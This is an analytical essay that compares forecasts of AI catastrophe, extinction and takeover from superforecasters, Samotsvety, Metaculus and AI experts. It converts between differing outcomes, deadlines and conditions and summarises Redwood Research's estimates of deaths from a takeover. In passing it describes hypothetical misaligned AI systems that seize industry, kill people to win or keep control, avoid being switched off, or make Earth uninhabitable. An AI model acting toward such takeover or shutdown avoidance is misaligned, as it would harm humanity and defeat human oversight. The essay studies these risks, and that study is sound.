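The team write-ups that Hadshar summarises contain many arguments that AI extinction is unlikely. The most common is that killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely hard. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes, who need nothing from the outside world, number about 10,000. If those tribes alone survived, the question would resolve no. Another team argued that humanity could survive even the worst bioweapon if a single tribe isolated itself completely. This is a good argument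 against literal extinction, but it is weaker for the tournament's question because a tribe of a few hundred would fall below the 5,000 threshold.

Several teams thought an AI system would have no reason to go after people in remote places. They doubted that a "paperclip maximizer", a standard example of an AI system that pursues a trivial goal regardless of the harm, would search every small island and jungle village for resources. They also thought an AI system trying to avoid being switched off wouldn't see remote villagers as a threat. One team compared the villagers to raccoons, which humans have no need to exterminate. Others expected AI systems to look for resources in space, where there are far more of them.

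An AI system would need control of mines, chip supply chains and robot factories to do without people. Gaining that control would take time, and one team expected the armed forces of the United States, China, Russia and other countries to use that time to fight back.

The teams also recorded arguments on the other side. The best of them describe extinction as a side effect, which doesn't require hunting anybody down. An AI system might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, or convert so much of the Earth into computing hardware that nobody could live there. Living in a remote place would not protect people from any of these.

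Remoteness is therefore a strong argument against extinction by pathogens, nuclear weapons or armed robots, but a weak one against extinction by an AI system that already controls the world's industry. How much it should lower a forecast depends on how powerful one expects AI systems to become, a major point of disagreement in the tournament.

These arguments about survivors don't apply to takeover, which need not kill anyone. One team argued that AI systems that got involved in human affairs would probably want "to control and not destroy", since people could be useful to them. This was a sensible reason for a lower forecast of catastrophe, but if the control were permanent and nobody had intended it, the same scenario would count as a yes on Samotsvety's question.

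Other arguments against extinction, if correct, also make takeover unlikely. Some teams doubted that current methods would lead to sufficiently advanced AI, expected governments to regulate it, or thought that nobody would let it run anything as dangerous as nuclear weapons. A superforecaster persuaded by these arguments would probably give takeover a low probability, though not necessarily as low as 0.38%. Someone who relied mostly on the arguments about the Sahara and uncontacted tribes could give a much higher one.

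### How many people a takeover would kill

Samotsvety's takeover forecast can also be converted in the other direction, by asking how many people a takeover would kill. The most detailed attempt is in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from an organisation that works on AI safety. The estimate there is that if misaligned AI systems take over, about half of the people alive will die on average, and that there is about a 25% chance of extinction. It combines three ways of dying:

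- AI systems expand industry so fast that the Earth becomes uninhabitable. This has a 15% chance of causing extinction.
- AI systems kill people to win control or to keep it. This has a 5% chance of causing extinction, if industrial expansion hasn't already done so.
- AI systems want to harm people for its own sake. This adds about 4%.

The figure for industrial expansion would be far higher if AI systems were completely indifferent to people. But sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources that the AI systems could eventually use, so even a very slight preference for human survival might be enough to protect them. Redwood Research puts the chance of at least a slight preference at about 85%, and the chance that it would fail to protect people at about 20%, for instance because rival AI systems were racing one another.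 That leaves roughly a 70% chance that AI systems have such a preference and that it is enough.

A reader agreed with much of this reasoning but put the chance that AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. With that number in place of the 85%, extinction becomes the usual result of a takeover. The 25% therefore depends heavily on a guess about the motives of future AI systems.

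Applying the estimate to Samotsvety's forecast gives about a 6% chance of extinction through takeover (25% × 25%). This is about 17 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, down from 87 times when takeover is compared directly with extinction.

The estimate that half of people die also says something about catastrophe. For the average to reach 50%, at least 44% of takeovers must kill more than a tenth of humanity. Even if each of those killed everyone and every other takeover killed exactly a tenth, the average would be only just 50%:

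$$0.44 \times 100\% + 0.56 \times 10\% \approx 50\%$$

Between 44% and 100% of takeovers would be catastrophes, so Samotsvety's 25% estimate for takeover implies an 11% to 25% chance of a catastrophic takeover. The lower end is close to the tournament experts' 12%, and the range is about 5 to 12 times the superforecasters' 2.13%.

These numbers are rough. Redwood Research counts extinction that takes up to 300 years, and it counts people as dead if AI systems drastically alter their minds without their consent. The tournament's definitions would exclude some of those cases, so 44% may be too high a minimum. But the calculation leaves out catastrophes that AI causes without taking over. Samotsvety's forecasters also did not endorse Redwood Research's view of what a takeover would be like.

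### Samotsvety's forecast of a million deaths

In October 2024, seven Samotsvety forecasters estimated the chance that various dangers would cause more than a million direct deaths in any one year of the next ten. They gave AI 10%, with individual answers from 1% to 40%, compared with 23% for war and 22% for natural pandemics. There is no good way to convert the 10% into a forecast of catastrophe as the tournament defines it.

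The 10% is hard to interpret partly because the categories overlap. An AI-designed biological weapon used in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and world war. At least one forecaster explicitly included wars fought with AI, along with deliberate misuse and takeover. Much of the 10% could therefore come from human conflicts in which AI makes the weapons deadlier.

The larger problem is that a catastrophe means 800 million deaths rather than a million, and nobody knows how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises. A common way to model disasters is a power law, under which each tenfold rise in deaths divides the probability by the same factor. The superforecasters' estimates for catastrophe (2.13%) and extinction (0.38%) imply a factor of 5.6. At that rate, the nearly three tenfold rises from a million deaths to 800 million would divide the probability by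 about 150, taking it from 10% to 0.07%. If each tenfold rise only halved the probability, the result would be 1.3%, about twenty times as high.

The first version can't be right over the whole scale. Applied backwards from the superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe, it gives a probability of more than 300% that AI will kill a million people in some year before 2100.

A smooth curve may be the wrong shape for AI risk. An accident with military AI might kill a few million people, while an AI takeover might kill billions or nobody, depending on the systems' goals. The likelihood of the smaller disasters is a poor guide to the likelihood of the larger ones.

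The seven forecasters' answers imply a chance of at most about 10% for an AI catastrophe by October 2034. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity within five years would cause an average of at least 160 million deaths a year, so it would also count as a yes on the 2024 question unless it killed mostly indirectly, for example through famine. The answers set no upper limit on the chance of a takeover, which might kill far fewer than a million people.

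### Which conversions to use

The conversion with the best data is between catastrophe and extinction within the tournament, because the same people answered both questions using the same definitions. Dividing the catastrophe figure for 2100 by 5.6 for superforecasters, or by 4 for experts, gives the extinction figure. Metaculus also has data for converting catastrophe to near extinction, but the answer to the 95% question fell from 68% in October 2024 to 30% a year later, so Metaculus and the tournament are better compared on catastrophe.

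Any conversion between forecasts of deaths and forecasts of takeover is a guess, including Redwood Research's, though Redwood at least explains its reasoning. The million-death forecast should be used only as an upper bound.

The superforecasters' extinction forecast of 0.38% can reasonably be converted to a broader outcome, such as existential catastrophe, by multiplying it by between 1 and about 5.6, which gives a range from 0.38% to 2.13%. Multiplying by 1 assumes that superforecasters see almost no chance of a permanent disaster that leaves people alive. Multiplying by 5.6 assumes that extinction and such disasters together are as likely as AI killing a tenth of humanity. The 5.6 multiplier could be too high, since humanity might recover from many catastrophes, or too low, since it ignores takeovers that kill few people.

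Samotsvety's 25% estimate for takeover is 15 to 87 times the values in this range. Anyone who thinks a takeover would probably be bloodless has a reason to use a multiplier above 5.6, but the tournament has no data on how much higher it should be.

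## Matching the time horizon and the date of the forecast

Every forecast has a deadline for the event and a date on which it was made. Samotsvety (2022) and the tournament both used 2100 as the deadline, and Samotsvety published its takeover forecast on 9 September, about seven weeks before the tournament closed, so the dates don't explain the gap between Samotsvety's 25% for takeover and the superforecasters' 2.13% for AI catastrophe. Dates matter much more in comparisons with Metaculus, whose figure of about 9% comes from 2025, and with well-known forecasts that use deadlines such as 2070 or 2120.

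### The risk in each year

The tournament's participants forecast AI catastrophe and AI extinction for three deadlines. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' medians for catastrophe as 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. Subtracting one figure from the next and dividing by the number of years between them gives the average risk per year:

$$\text{yearly risk} = \frac{p_{\text{later}} - p_{\text{earlier}}}{\text{years between}} \qquad\qquad \frac{2.13 - 0.73}{50} = 0.028$$

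The table applies this to several of the tournament's forecasts, counting eight years from 2022 to 2030. Yearly risks are in percentage points.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Per year to 2030 | Per year, 2030–2050 | Per year, 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.001 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
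| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.00001 | 0.0015 | 0.007 |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.0025 | 0.054 | 0.038 |
| Nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.06 | 0.067 | 0.043 |

Superforecasters saw almost no risk of an AI catastrophe before 2030, but nearly 30 times as much risk per year for the following two decades. For nuclear weapons, they forecast about the same yearly risk of catastrophe before and after 2030. This difference makes sense because the weapons that could cause a nuclear catastrophe already exist, whereas most superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe would need much more advanced systems than those of 2022.

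The drop from 0.036 to 0.028 after 2050 is too small to mean much. Among the 16 superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, the yearly risk rises slightly instead, from 0.023 before 2050 to 0.027 after. The change is clearer for extinction, where the superforecasters' yearly risk is nearly five times as high after 2050 as in the two decades before, while the experts' falls by about a third.

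Strictly, the yearly risk should be the chance of a catastrophe in a given year if none has happened yet, which is a little higher. The correction hardly matters at these probabilities. It raises the superforecasters' yearly risk after 2050 from 0.028% to 0.0284% and the experts' from 0.14% to 0.15%. It would matter more for someone who put the total risk at 25% or 50%.

### Forecasts for 2070

The superforecasters gave 2.13% for 2100, and their median for 2030 was 0.01%. A common shortcut is to spread the 2100 forecast evenly over the years. Spreading 2.13% over 78 years adds 0.027 points a year and gives 0.22% by 2030, which is 22 times their actual median.

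For 2070, a year the tournament didn't ask about, it is better to start from the 2050 median and add 20 years at the later rate:

$$0.73\% + 20 \times 0.028\% = 1.29\%$$

The shortcut gives 1.31%, so it does no harm here, but this is partly luck, because the very low risk before 2030 and the higher risk before 2050 happen to cancel out. They don't cancel out for extinction. Spreading the 0.38% evenly gives 0.14% by 2050, compared with the superforecasters' median of 0.03%, and 0.23% by 2070, compared with 0.17% from the better method.

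Interpolation assumes that the risk is the same in every year between 2050 and 2070. If the cumulative probability instead grew by a fixed proportion each year, the catastrophe figure for 2070 would be 1.12%. Any value between 0.73% and 2.13% is consistent with the medians, but the plausible values are close to 1.2%.

Carlsmith's report gives a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, and Hadshar's table sets this beside the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. The odds ratio between the two is about 14. Adjusting the superforecasters' forecast to 2070 lowers it to 0.17% and raises the ratio to about 31. Toby Ord's estimate of 10% runs to 2120, so matching its date narrows the gap. Extending the superforecasters' forecast by 20 years at its later rate raises it to 0.52% and lowers the ratio from 29 to 21. Carlsmith and Ord were both forecasting a broader outcome than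 extinction, so part of each gap comes from the difference in outcomes.

### When Metaculus users expect the catastrophe

In Metaculus' *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century* (2019), forecasters estimate only the date of the catastrophe, assuming that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity before 2100. In the winter of 2024–25, the median from 161 forecasters was June 2036, with a quarter of the probability before the end of July 2029 and three quarters before late January 2051. By August 2025 the median had moved only to October 2036.

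In October 2025, Metaculus forecasts implied an 8.9% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Multiplying these shares by 8.9% gives figures for earlier deadlines. The 2070 row assumes the risk is spread evenly between 2051 and 2100.

| Deadline | Share of Metaculus's risk | Metaculus | Superforecasters | Gap | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 (Metaculus: July 2029) | 25% | 2.2% | 0.01% | about 230 | 0.35% |
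| 2050 | 75% | 6.7% | 0.73% | 9.7 | 5% |
| 2070 | 85% | 7.5% | 1.29% | 6.2 | 7.8% |
| 2100 | 100% | 8.9% | 2.13% | 4.5 | 12% |

The ratio of Metaculus's estimate to the superforecasters' is more than twice as high for 2050 as for 2100. Nearly nine tenths of the percentage-point difference between their 2100 estimates comes from the years before 2050. For the half-century after that, their estimates are fairly close, at 2.2 points for Metaculus and 1.4 for the superforecasters. The experts assign much more risk to that later period, 7 points, so Metaculus is above them for 2050 and below them for 2100.

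Spreading the risk evenly also goes wrong for Metaculus. Dividing the 8.9% over the 75 years from 2025 would give 5.3% by 2070, compared with 7.5% in the table.

The first row is hard to believe because it implies that AI is more likely to kill a tenth of humanity by July 2029 than the superforecasters thought it was by the end of the century. Probably few Metaculus users would defend that number if they saw it written out. It may be so high partly because few people revisit the timing question. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* notes that the median had stayed between 2035 and 2037 for over a year, and suggests that a shortage of new predictions was partly responsible. Only three more people had forecast by August 2025. The most likely years were 2027 to 2030, and some of that probability may come from old forecasts that nobody has updated.

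The wider gap at 2050 doesn't depend on these details. If only half of Metaculus's risk fell before 2050, its estimate of the risk by 2050 would be about 4.5%, still more than 6 times the superforecasters'. The gap at 2050 would match the gap at 2100 only if Metaculus users put about 36% of the risk before 2050, as the superforecasters put 34% there. Metaculus users and the superforecasters therefore disagree about timing as well as about the total.

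Samotsvety never gave a takeover forecast for 2050, but its AGI forecasts allow a rough estimate for 2042. In the same 2022 survey, the group gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and 73% by 2100, which puts about 44% of this century's chance of AGI before autumn 2042. If a takeover is equally likely whenever AGI arrives, and follows soon after, the 25% for 2100 becomes about 11% for 2042. The superforecasters' figure for catastrophe by 2042 is about 0.44%, so the ratio between the two groups' odds is 28 instead of 15. Here too, an earlier deadline makes the disagreement look larger. The Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern over far longer periods in its 2023 study, where sceptics and worried forecasters disagreed less about the next thousand years.

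None of these groups will learn much from waiting. If no AI catastrophe happens by 2050, this would favour the superforecasters over Metaculus users by only 1.06 to 1, because the superforecasters gave that outcome a 99.3% chance and Metaculus users implied about 93.3%.

### Metaculus's figures since 2019

The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Metaculus's figures have kept changing since, so the date someone recorded them matters.

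The reader who compared Samotsvety's 25% with a Metaculus estimate of 2% to 2.5% in September 2022 linked to a summary of the Ragnarök series, not to a specific question. Besiroglu (2019), who also wrote the questions, published that summary, *Ragnarök series*, in October 2019. The 2% to 2.5% was probably a figure for near extinction, since in June 2022 the figure for AI catastrophe was about 3% and the figure for near extinction from all causes was just under 2%. The reader was therefore probably comparing the risk of AI takeover with the risk that 95% of humanity dies, possibly using Metaculus numbers that were three years old.

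The tournament team had a similar problem. Its 2023 post quotes Metaculus at 3.99% for AI catastrophe and 1.9% for near extinction. Both figures match those Tamay (2021) first posted in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* in February 2021, about 20 months before the tournament closed. He has updated the post twice since then.

| Date | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Method |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 3.99% | Metaculus prediction |
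| June 2022 | 3.06% | Metaculus prediction |
| September 2023 | 6.16% | Metaculus prediction |
| October 2024 | 11% | Community prediction |
| Winter 2024–25 | 12.9% | Community prediction |
| Early 2025 | 13.2% | Community prediction |
| October 2025 | 8.9% | Community prediction |
| June 2026 | 8.8% | Community prediction |

The rows don't form a single series because Tamay used the Metaculus prediction, while the later rows multiply community predictions, which tend to be higher. In May 2021, a reader commented under Tamay's post that the community put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 24%, and a Metaculus employee replied that the Metaculus prediction was lower. The cause question was at about 22% around that time, so the community's forecasts implied a 5.3% chance of an AI catastrophe, compared with Tamay's 3.99%. Some of the apparent rise from 3% to 9% therefore comes from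 switching to community predictions.

The rise between June 2022 and September 2023 is more reliable, because both figures use the same method. The estimated odds of an AI catastrophe roughly doubled in those 15 months. Tamay's other figures show little sign of a general turn to pessimism. Nuclear war rose from 1.87% to 2.86%, but biotechnology fell from 2.21% to 1.52%. The total for all seven causes rose from 9.7% to 12.7%, and AI's increase of 3.1 points is as large as that whole net change. The release of ChatGPT and the public argument about AI that followed are the obvious explanation, though Tamay doesn't offer one.

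The community figure peaked at 13.2% in early 2025 and has since fallen by about a third. Almost all of the fall comes from the Metaculus question about AI's share of the risk, which dropped from 36.9%, with 380 forecasters, to 25% by June 2026, with 468. The other input, the chance of any catastrophe, has barely moved. Tamay's population question was at 35% in both the winter of 2024–25 and August 2025. It is strange that forecasters became less worried about AI during a period of very rapid progress. New forecasters with different views may explain more of the fall than people changing their minds.

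These figures have long been volatile. In August 2019, Metaculus (2019) asked when the odds of an AI catastrophe would either halve or double. The median answer from 26 forecasters was November 2022, and they gave only a one-in-four chance that it would happen before September 2020. It had happened by 1 March 2020, about six months after the question opened. A twofold difference between Metaculus and another group is therefore no larger than the change in Metaculus's own estimate over those six months.

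### Metaculus and the superforecasters in 2022

Tamay's June 2022 update is the closest in time to the tournament, which began that month. It gives a 3.06% chance of an AI catastrophe, about 1.5 times the superforecasters' 2.13%. It gives a 1.56% chance of near extinction from AI, within the 0.38% to 2.13% range that the superforecasters' answers allow.

The tournament ran until the end of October 2022. If the Metaculus figure rose steadily from June 2022 to September 2023, it would have reached about 4% by then, and the gap would be 1.9. Much of the rise probably came after ChatGPT's release, so the October figure was likely between the June figure and 4%.

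The agreement extends beyond AI. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 9.05%, while Metaculus's forecasts for seven causes sum to 9.7%. Their main disagreement was over nuclear war, which the superforecasters put at 4% and Metaculus at 1.87%.

The Metaculus prediction may make the two groups look closer than they were, because its adjustment for agreement among forecasters pushes small probabilities down. If the ratio of the community prediction to the Metaculus prediction was the same in June 2022 as in early 2021, the community prediction would have implied about 4.1%, for a gap of 1.9. If the community prediction was twice the Metaculus prediction, the gap would be 3. The two differed by even more in the figures Dickens complained about, where the community's chance of near extinction was over three times the Metaculus prediction.

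The Metaculus prediction is still the fairer one to compare with superforecasters, because both depend on people with good forecasting records. On that basis, Metaculus and the superforecasters nearly agreed in 2022. The 4.5-fold gap between the superforecasters' 2022 estimate and Metaculus's October 2025 figure is the product of three factors: about 1.5 from the original difference, 2.1 from the rise in Metaculus's figure up to September 2023, and 1.5 from later changes, including the switch to the community prediction.

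Comparing forecasts from different years can also change which groups seem to agree. In 2022, Samotsvety's 25% for takeover was well above both other forecasts, with a gap of about 11 to the Metaculus figure for catastrophe and 15 to the superforecasters' estimate. Comparing Samotsvety's 2022 forecast with Metaculus's 2025 figure cuts the gap to 3.4, and Metaculus then seems closer to Samotsvety than to the superforecasters.

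If the superforecasters had reacted to the events of 2022 and 2023 as strongly as Metaculus did, doubling their odds, their estimate would have risen from 2.13% to about 4.3%. They may have reacted less, since the tournament's debates had hardly moved them. However, a new and widely used AI system is a different kind of evidence from a teammate's argument.

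## Matching the condition

Some forecasts are conditional on another event happening or not happening first. Samotsvety's 25% for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 assumes that no other catastrophe strikes before APS-AI (advanced, planning, strategically aware AI) exists. The group's 38% for an existential catastrophe from AI assumes that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' 2.13% for AI catastrophe and 0.38% for AI extinction are unconditional, so they also cover futures in which AI research stalls for the rest of the century.

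Assuming that no other catastrophe happens first changes a forecast very little, but assuming AGI by 2070 can multiply it several times, especially for forecasters who doubt that AGI will come so soon.

### Barring an earlier catastrophe

Suppose that a catastrophe before APS-AI would rule out a takeover for the rest of the century. Samotsvety's forecast without the condition would then be:

$$P(\text{takeover}) = P(\text{takeover} \mid \text{no earlier catastrophe}) \times P(\text{no earlier catastrophe})$$

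The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 9.05%. Reducing Samotsvety's 25% takeover forecast to account for all of that risk gives 25% × 0.91, or 22.7%, and the gap between it and the superforecasters' 2.13% falls from 15 to 13.5. This overstates the effect, because some of the 9.05% is risk from AI itself, some of it falls after APS-AI would exist, and a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity might only delay AI research.

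Samotsvety's forecasters may have thought an earlier catastrophe was slightly more likely than that. In the same 2022 survey, they gave an 81% chance of transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe, and a 73% chance of AGI by 2100 without that condition. If the two terms meant roughly the same thing to them, the ratio implies about a 10% chance that a catastrophe prevents AGI (73/81 ≈ 0.90). The five forecasters who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism gave 86% and 77%, almost the same ratio.

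In Samotsvety (2023), a January update of the group's AGI forecasts, two of the eight forecasters put the chance that AGI ever arrives at only 80% to 90%, because something else might permanently wreck civilisation first. One of them thought this danger would grow as people used more advanced AI, for example in the command of nuclear weapons. A 20% chance of such a disaster would lower the 25% to 20%, leaving a gap of 11.5.

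Metaculus users are more pessimistic about catastrophes in general. In November 2025 they gave a 35% chance of one by 2100 and a 28% chance that AI would be the cause if one occurred, which leaves about a 25% chance of a catastrophe from other causes. If all of those other catastrophes came early enough to prevent an AI takeover, Samotsvety's forecast would be 19% and the gap would still be about 11 percentage points.

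### A published mix-up

A one-sentence summary of several forecasts can easily leave out their conditions. Soon after Samotsvety's forecasts came out, the newsletter *Future Matters* compared the group's 25% for takeover with its 38% for existential catastrophe and concluded that takeover made up about two-thirds of its overall AI risk (25/38 is 66%).

Eli Lifland, who had run the survey, pointed out the mistake. The 38% applies only to futures in which AGI arrives by 2070. The 25% also covers futures in which advanced AI never arrives, and those pull it down. To put the two on the same footing, he divided the 25% by the group's 81% chance of transformative AI by 2100:

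$$\frac{0.25}{0.81} \approx 31\% \qquad\qquad \frac{0.31}{0.38} \approx 82\%$$

The newsletter's editors accepted the correction, and Future Matters now puts takeover at roughly four-fifths of the risk. Lifland's description of the survey fits the corrected version better. The 38% covers any existential catastrophe caused by AI, and he wrote that he gave takeover most of the weight, though other kinds also mattered to him.

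The four-fifths figure is approximate, because the 81% is for 2100 and the 38% assumes AGI by 2070. If Samotsvety's forecasters thought an early AGI more dangerous than a late one, takeover's share of the risk would be higher than 82%. The same calculation for the five less-engaged forecasters, whose corresponding estimates were 14%, 86% and 23%, gives a share of 71%.

Comparing Samotsvety's 38% with the superforecasters' 0.38% would be a bigger version of the same mistake. The odds differ by a factor of about 160, but a good part of that gap exists only because Samotsvety was asked to assume AGI.

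### The closest match

According to Hadshar, the Forecasting Research Institute's post-tournament survey asked participants to "Assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arisen by 2070" and give the chance of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. Samotsvety's forecasters had given the chance of "existential catastrophe from AI, conditional on AGI being developed by 2070".

Both groups used essentially the same idea of AGI, which came from the Future Fund, a grant-making body of the FTX Foundation. Beckstead, who worked there, described a world in which a computer program could do any person's job for $25 an hour or less, including jobs in companies run entirely by AI. The follow-up survey used a shortened version of his description.

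The answers were:

| Group | AI extinction by 2100, no condition | Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (78) | 0.225% | 1% | 3% |
| Tournament's AI experts (21 to 23) | 2% | 6% | 7% |

The unconditional figures are lower than the 0.38% and 3% from the full tournament because they include only people who answered the survey.

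Samotsvety's question has no end date, so the forecasts for 2200 are the better comparison. Samotsvety's 38% is odds of about 1 to 1.6, and the superforecasters' 3% is odds of 1 to 32, so Samotsvety's odds are about 20 times as high. Compared with the 1% for 2100, they would be about 61 times as high. The five less-engaged Samotsvety forecasters averaged 23%, which puts their odds at just under 10 times those of the 3% forecast. Individual answers varied widely within both Samotsvety averages, ranging from 4% to 98% across the whole group.

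These questions still differ in the outcomes and causes they cover. Samotsvety's question covers more outcomes than extinction, which makes the gap look larger than the disagreement. The difference in causes makes it look smaller, because Samotsvety's forecasters considered only catastrophes from AI, while the survey question names no cause. Anyone who answered the survey question literally would have included nuclear war, engineered diseases and asteroids.

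Superforecasters gave 1% for extinction when asked to assume AGI, and also 1% in the main tournament for extinction from all causes by 2100, without that assumption. They more likely thought mostly about AI when asked about AGI than believed that AGI adds nothing to the risk. The tournament's medians for extinction from nuclear weapons, disease and natural disasters such as asteroid impacts add up to only about 0.09%, which would leave AI with nine-tenths of the 1%.

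But those causes and AI's 0.38% together come to only 0.47%, about half of the 1% for all causes. Superforecasters may have reserved the other half point for unlisted dangers, or the medians for separate causes may not sum to the median for all causes. If they allowed the same half point in the survey, AI's part of the conditional 1% would be about 0.4%. Hadshar observes that superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecasts when they assumed AGI, but this compares AI extinction without that assumption to extinction from any cause with it. The forecast for AI alone could have increased as little as twofold.

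The answers were also less careful than the tournament's. Hadshar and the Institute note in a companion post on AI timelines that forecasters were not rewarded for accuracy and did not discuss the questions with each other. The survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so some people answered before ChatGPT came out and others after.

Another result suggests that superforecasters were choosing rough, round numbers. The survey repeated the extinction questions for transformative AI, defined as world economic output rising more than 15% above its previous peak in a single year, instead of AGI. Superforecasters thought transformative AI was less than a third as likely as AGI by 2070 (3.8% against 13%), but gave the same 1% and 3% for extinction if it happened. The AI experts gave different estimates for the two, 6% by 2100 given AGI and 3% given transformative AI.

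The superforecasters thought AGI by 2070 was improbable, so they had to imagine AI progressing much faster than they expected. For Samotsvety's forecasters, it was closer to what they expected. People may well be worse at judging the consequences of events they don't expect.

On a similar question in September 2022, Beckstead published a 15% chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, losing control of it would lead to extinction or drastically limit humanity's potential. His question also has no end date. In odds, his 15% is about 6 times the superforecasters' 3%, and Samotsvety's 38% is about 3.5 times his. The Future Fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved the 15% down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. The gap between Samotsvety's and the superforecasters' answers was therefore more than enough to change how a major funder spent its money,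 although the FTX bankruptcy soon made the prizes irrelevant.

### How much timelines can explain

The superforecasters might have given low forecasts for AI extinction because they doubted that AGI would come in time, or because they thought it would be fairly safe. The survey answers make it possible to estimate how much each belief contributed. The tool is the law of total probability, which splits an event's probability according to whether some other event happens:

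$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(\text{AGI}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{AGI}) + P(\text{no AGI}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{no AGI})$$

Here "AGI" means AGI by 2070, and extinction means extinction by 2100. Superforecasters in the survey put AGI by 2070 at 13%. With the 1% for extinction if it arrives, the first term is:

$$0.13 \times 1\% = 0.13\%$$

That is 0.13 percentage points of their 0.225%. The other 0.095 points have to come from the 87% of futures without AGI by 2070, which implies a 0.11% chance of extinction in those futures (0.095/0.87).

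A risk of 0.11% without AGI by 2070 is consistent, since AGI could still arrive between 2070 and 2100. Under the Future Fund's full definition, AI that caused human extinction would automatically count as AGI, so any AI extinction before 2070 belongs in the first term, and the 0.11% must come from AGI that arrives later. The superforecasters' forecasts for different deadlines fit this reasonably well, because they imply that more than half of the AI extinction risk this century comes after 2070.

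Now suppose the superforecasters became nearly certain of AGI by 2070 and changed nothing else. At 90%, the total would be:

$$0.90 \times 1\% + 0.10 \times 0.11\% \approx 0.91\%$$

This is about four times 0.225%. Even complete certainty would raise the estimate only to 1%, which is 4.4 times 0.225%. Different expectations about when AGI will arrive can therefore account for a factor of about four at most. If part of the 1% is risk from causes other than AI, the true factor is smaller.

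The experts' answers split similarly. They put AGI by 2070 at 20% and extinction given AGI at 6%, which accounts for 1.2 points of their 2% total. Raising the probability of AGI to 90% would bring that total to 5.5%, less than triple.

Superforecasters' extinction estimate would probably rise more if they adopted Samotsvety's view of the danger than if they adopted its timeline. Samotsvety gave no forecast for 2070, but a straight line between its AGI forecasts of 32% by 2042 and 73% by 2100 gives about 52%. Superforecasters who adopted this timeline and kept their own view of the danger would put extinction at 0.57%. If they instead kept their 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and adopted Samotsvety's 38% as the risk given AGI, they would reach about 5%. The 38% is for a broader outcome than extinction, so the 5% is too high, but it would have to be about nine times too high for the two changes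 to have the same effect.

A group's medians don't have to obey this law, even if every member's own answers do. Suppose three people each see no risk at all without AGI:

| | AGI by 2070 | Extinction, given AGI | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Second person | 13% | 5% | 0.65% |
| Third person | 5% | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Median | 13% | 1% | 0.6% |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.13%, less than a quarter of the true median of 0.6%, even though each person's answers are consistent. The 0.13 points might therefore be some way off what superforecasters believed. In addition, the 0.225% comes from the tournament, while the other two figures come from the later survey, by which time some people may have changed their minds. A proper test would multiply each person's own answers and then take the median.

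### When forecasters expected AGI

Samotsvety's eleven forecasters gave an average probability of 32% for AGI by 2042 and 73% by 2100. Their individual estimates ranged from 10% to 70% for 2042 and from 45% to 80% for 2100. Superforecasters had given 13% for 2070, lower than Samotsvety's 32% for 2042.

Superforecasters look less sceptical on the tournament's other questions. One was about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar and the Institute report medians of 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, the last slightly above Samotsvety's 73% for AGI. Another was about when an AI system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human, as well as answer expert questions, solve programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The median date was 2060.

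The 20.5% for 2050 and the 13% for 2070 can both be right only if Bostrom would use the term AGI for something much weaker than cheap AI that can replace all human labour, which he quite possibly would. About 30 superforecasters answered the Bostrom question, and 78 answered the survey.

When asked directly, superforecasters in the survey gave transformative AI a 3.8% chance by 2070. The Institute got about 35% when it put superforecasters' predictions about computing prices, spending and software efficiency into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when enough computing power to train transformative AI will be affordable. Cotra's definition is looser than the survey's, which requires 15% growth in a year, and having enough computing power isn't the same as having the AI. But a ninefold difference suggests that superforecasters had no settled view of the question.

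Samotsvety's 2023 update used a different definition of AGI, a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for knowledge who could consult experts. Its forecasters' average probabilities of AGI were 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Four months earlier, the group had given 32% by late 2042. Either it now expected AGI more than a decade sooner, or the new definition was easier to meet, or both.

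Samotsvety's members attributed their revised forecast to more time to think, experience with the latest systems and new investment, such as Microsoft's talks with OpenAI. They also relied less on general rules for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, and more on imagining AI progress year by year. They warned that the 2030 figure depended heavily on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan, and thought AGI by 2030 about 20% more likely if China did neither.

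Superforecasters' estimates also rose, or at least a different group gave higher ones. Good Judgment collected forecasts from superforecasters in September 2022, let them challenge one another on a shared platform, and collected final forecasts in May 2023. The medians were 12% for AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The 40% is about three times the tournament superforecasters' 13%, though the two groups had different members and the Good Judgment group had seen several more months of AI progress. On these figures, Samotsvety's odds of AGI were about 3.5 times as high for the early 2040s (32% against 12%) and 1.8 times as high for 2100 (73% against 60%).

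### How the timelines have aged

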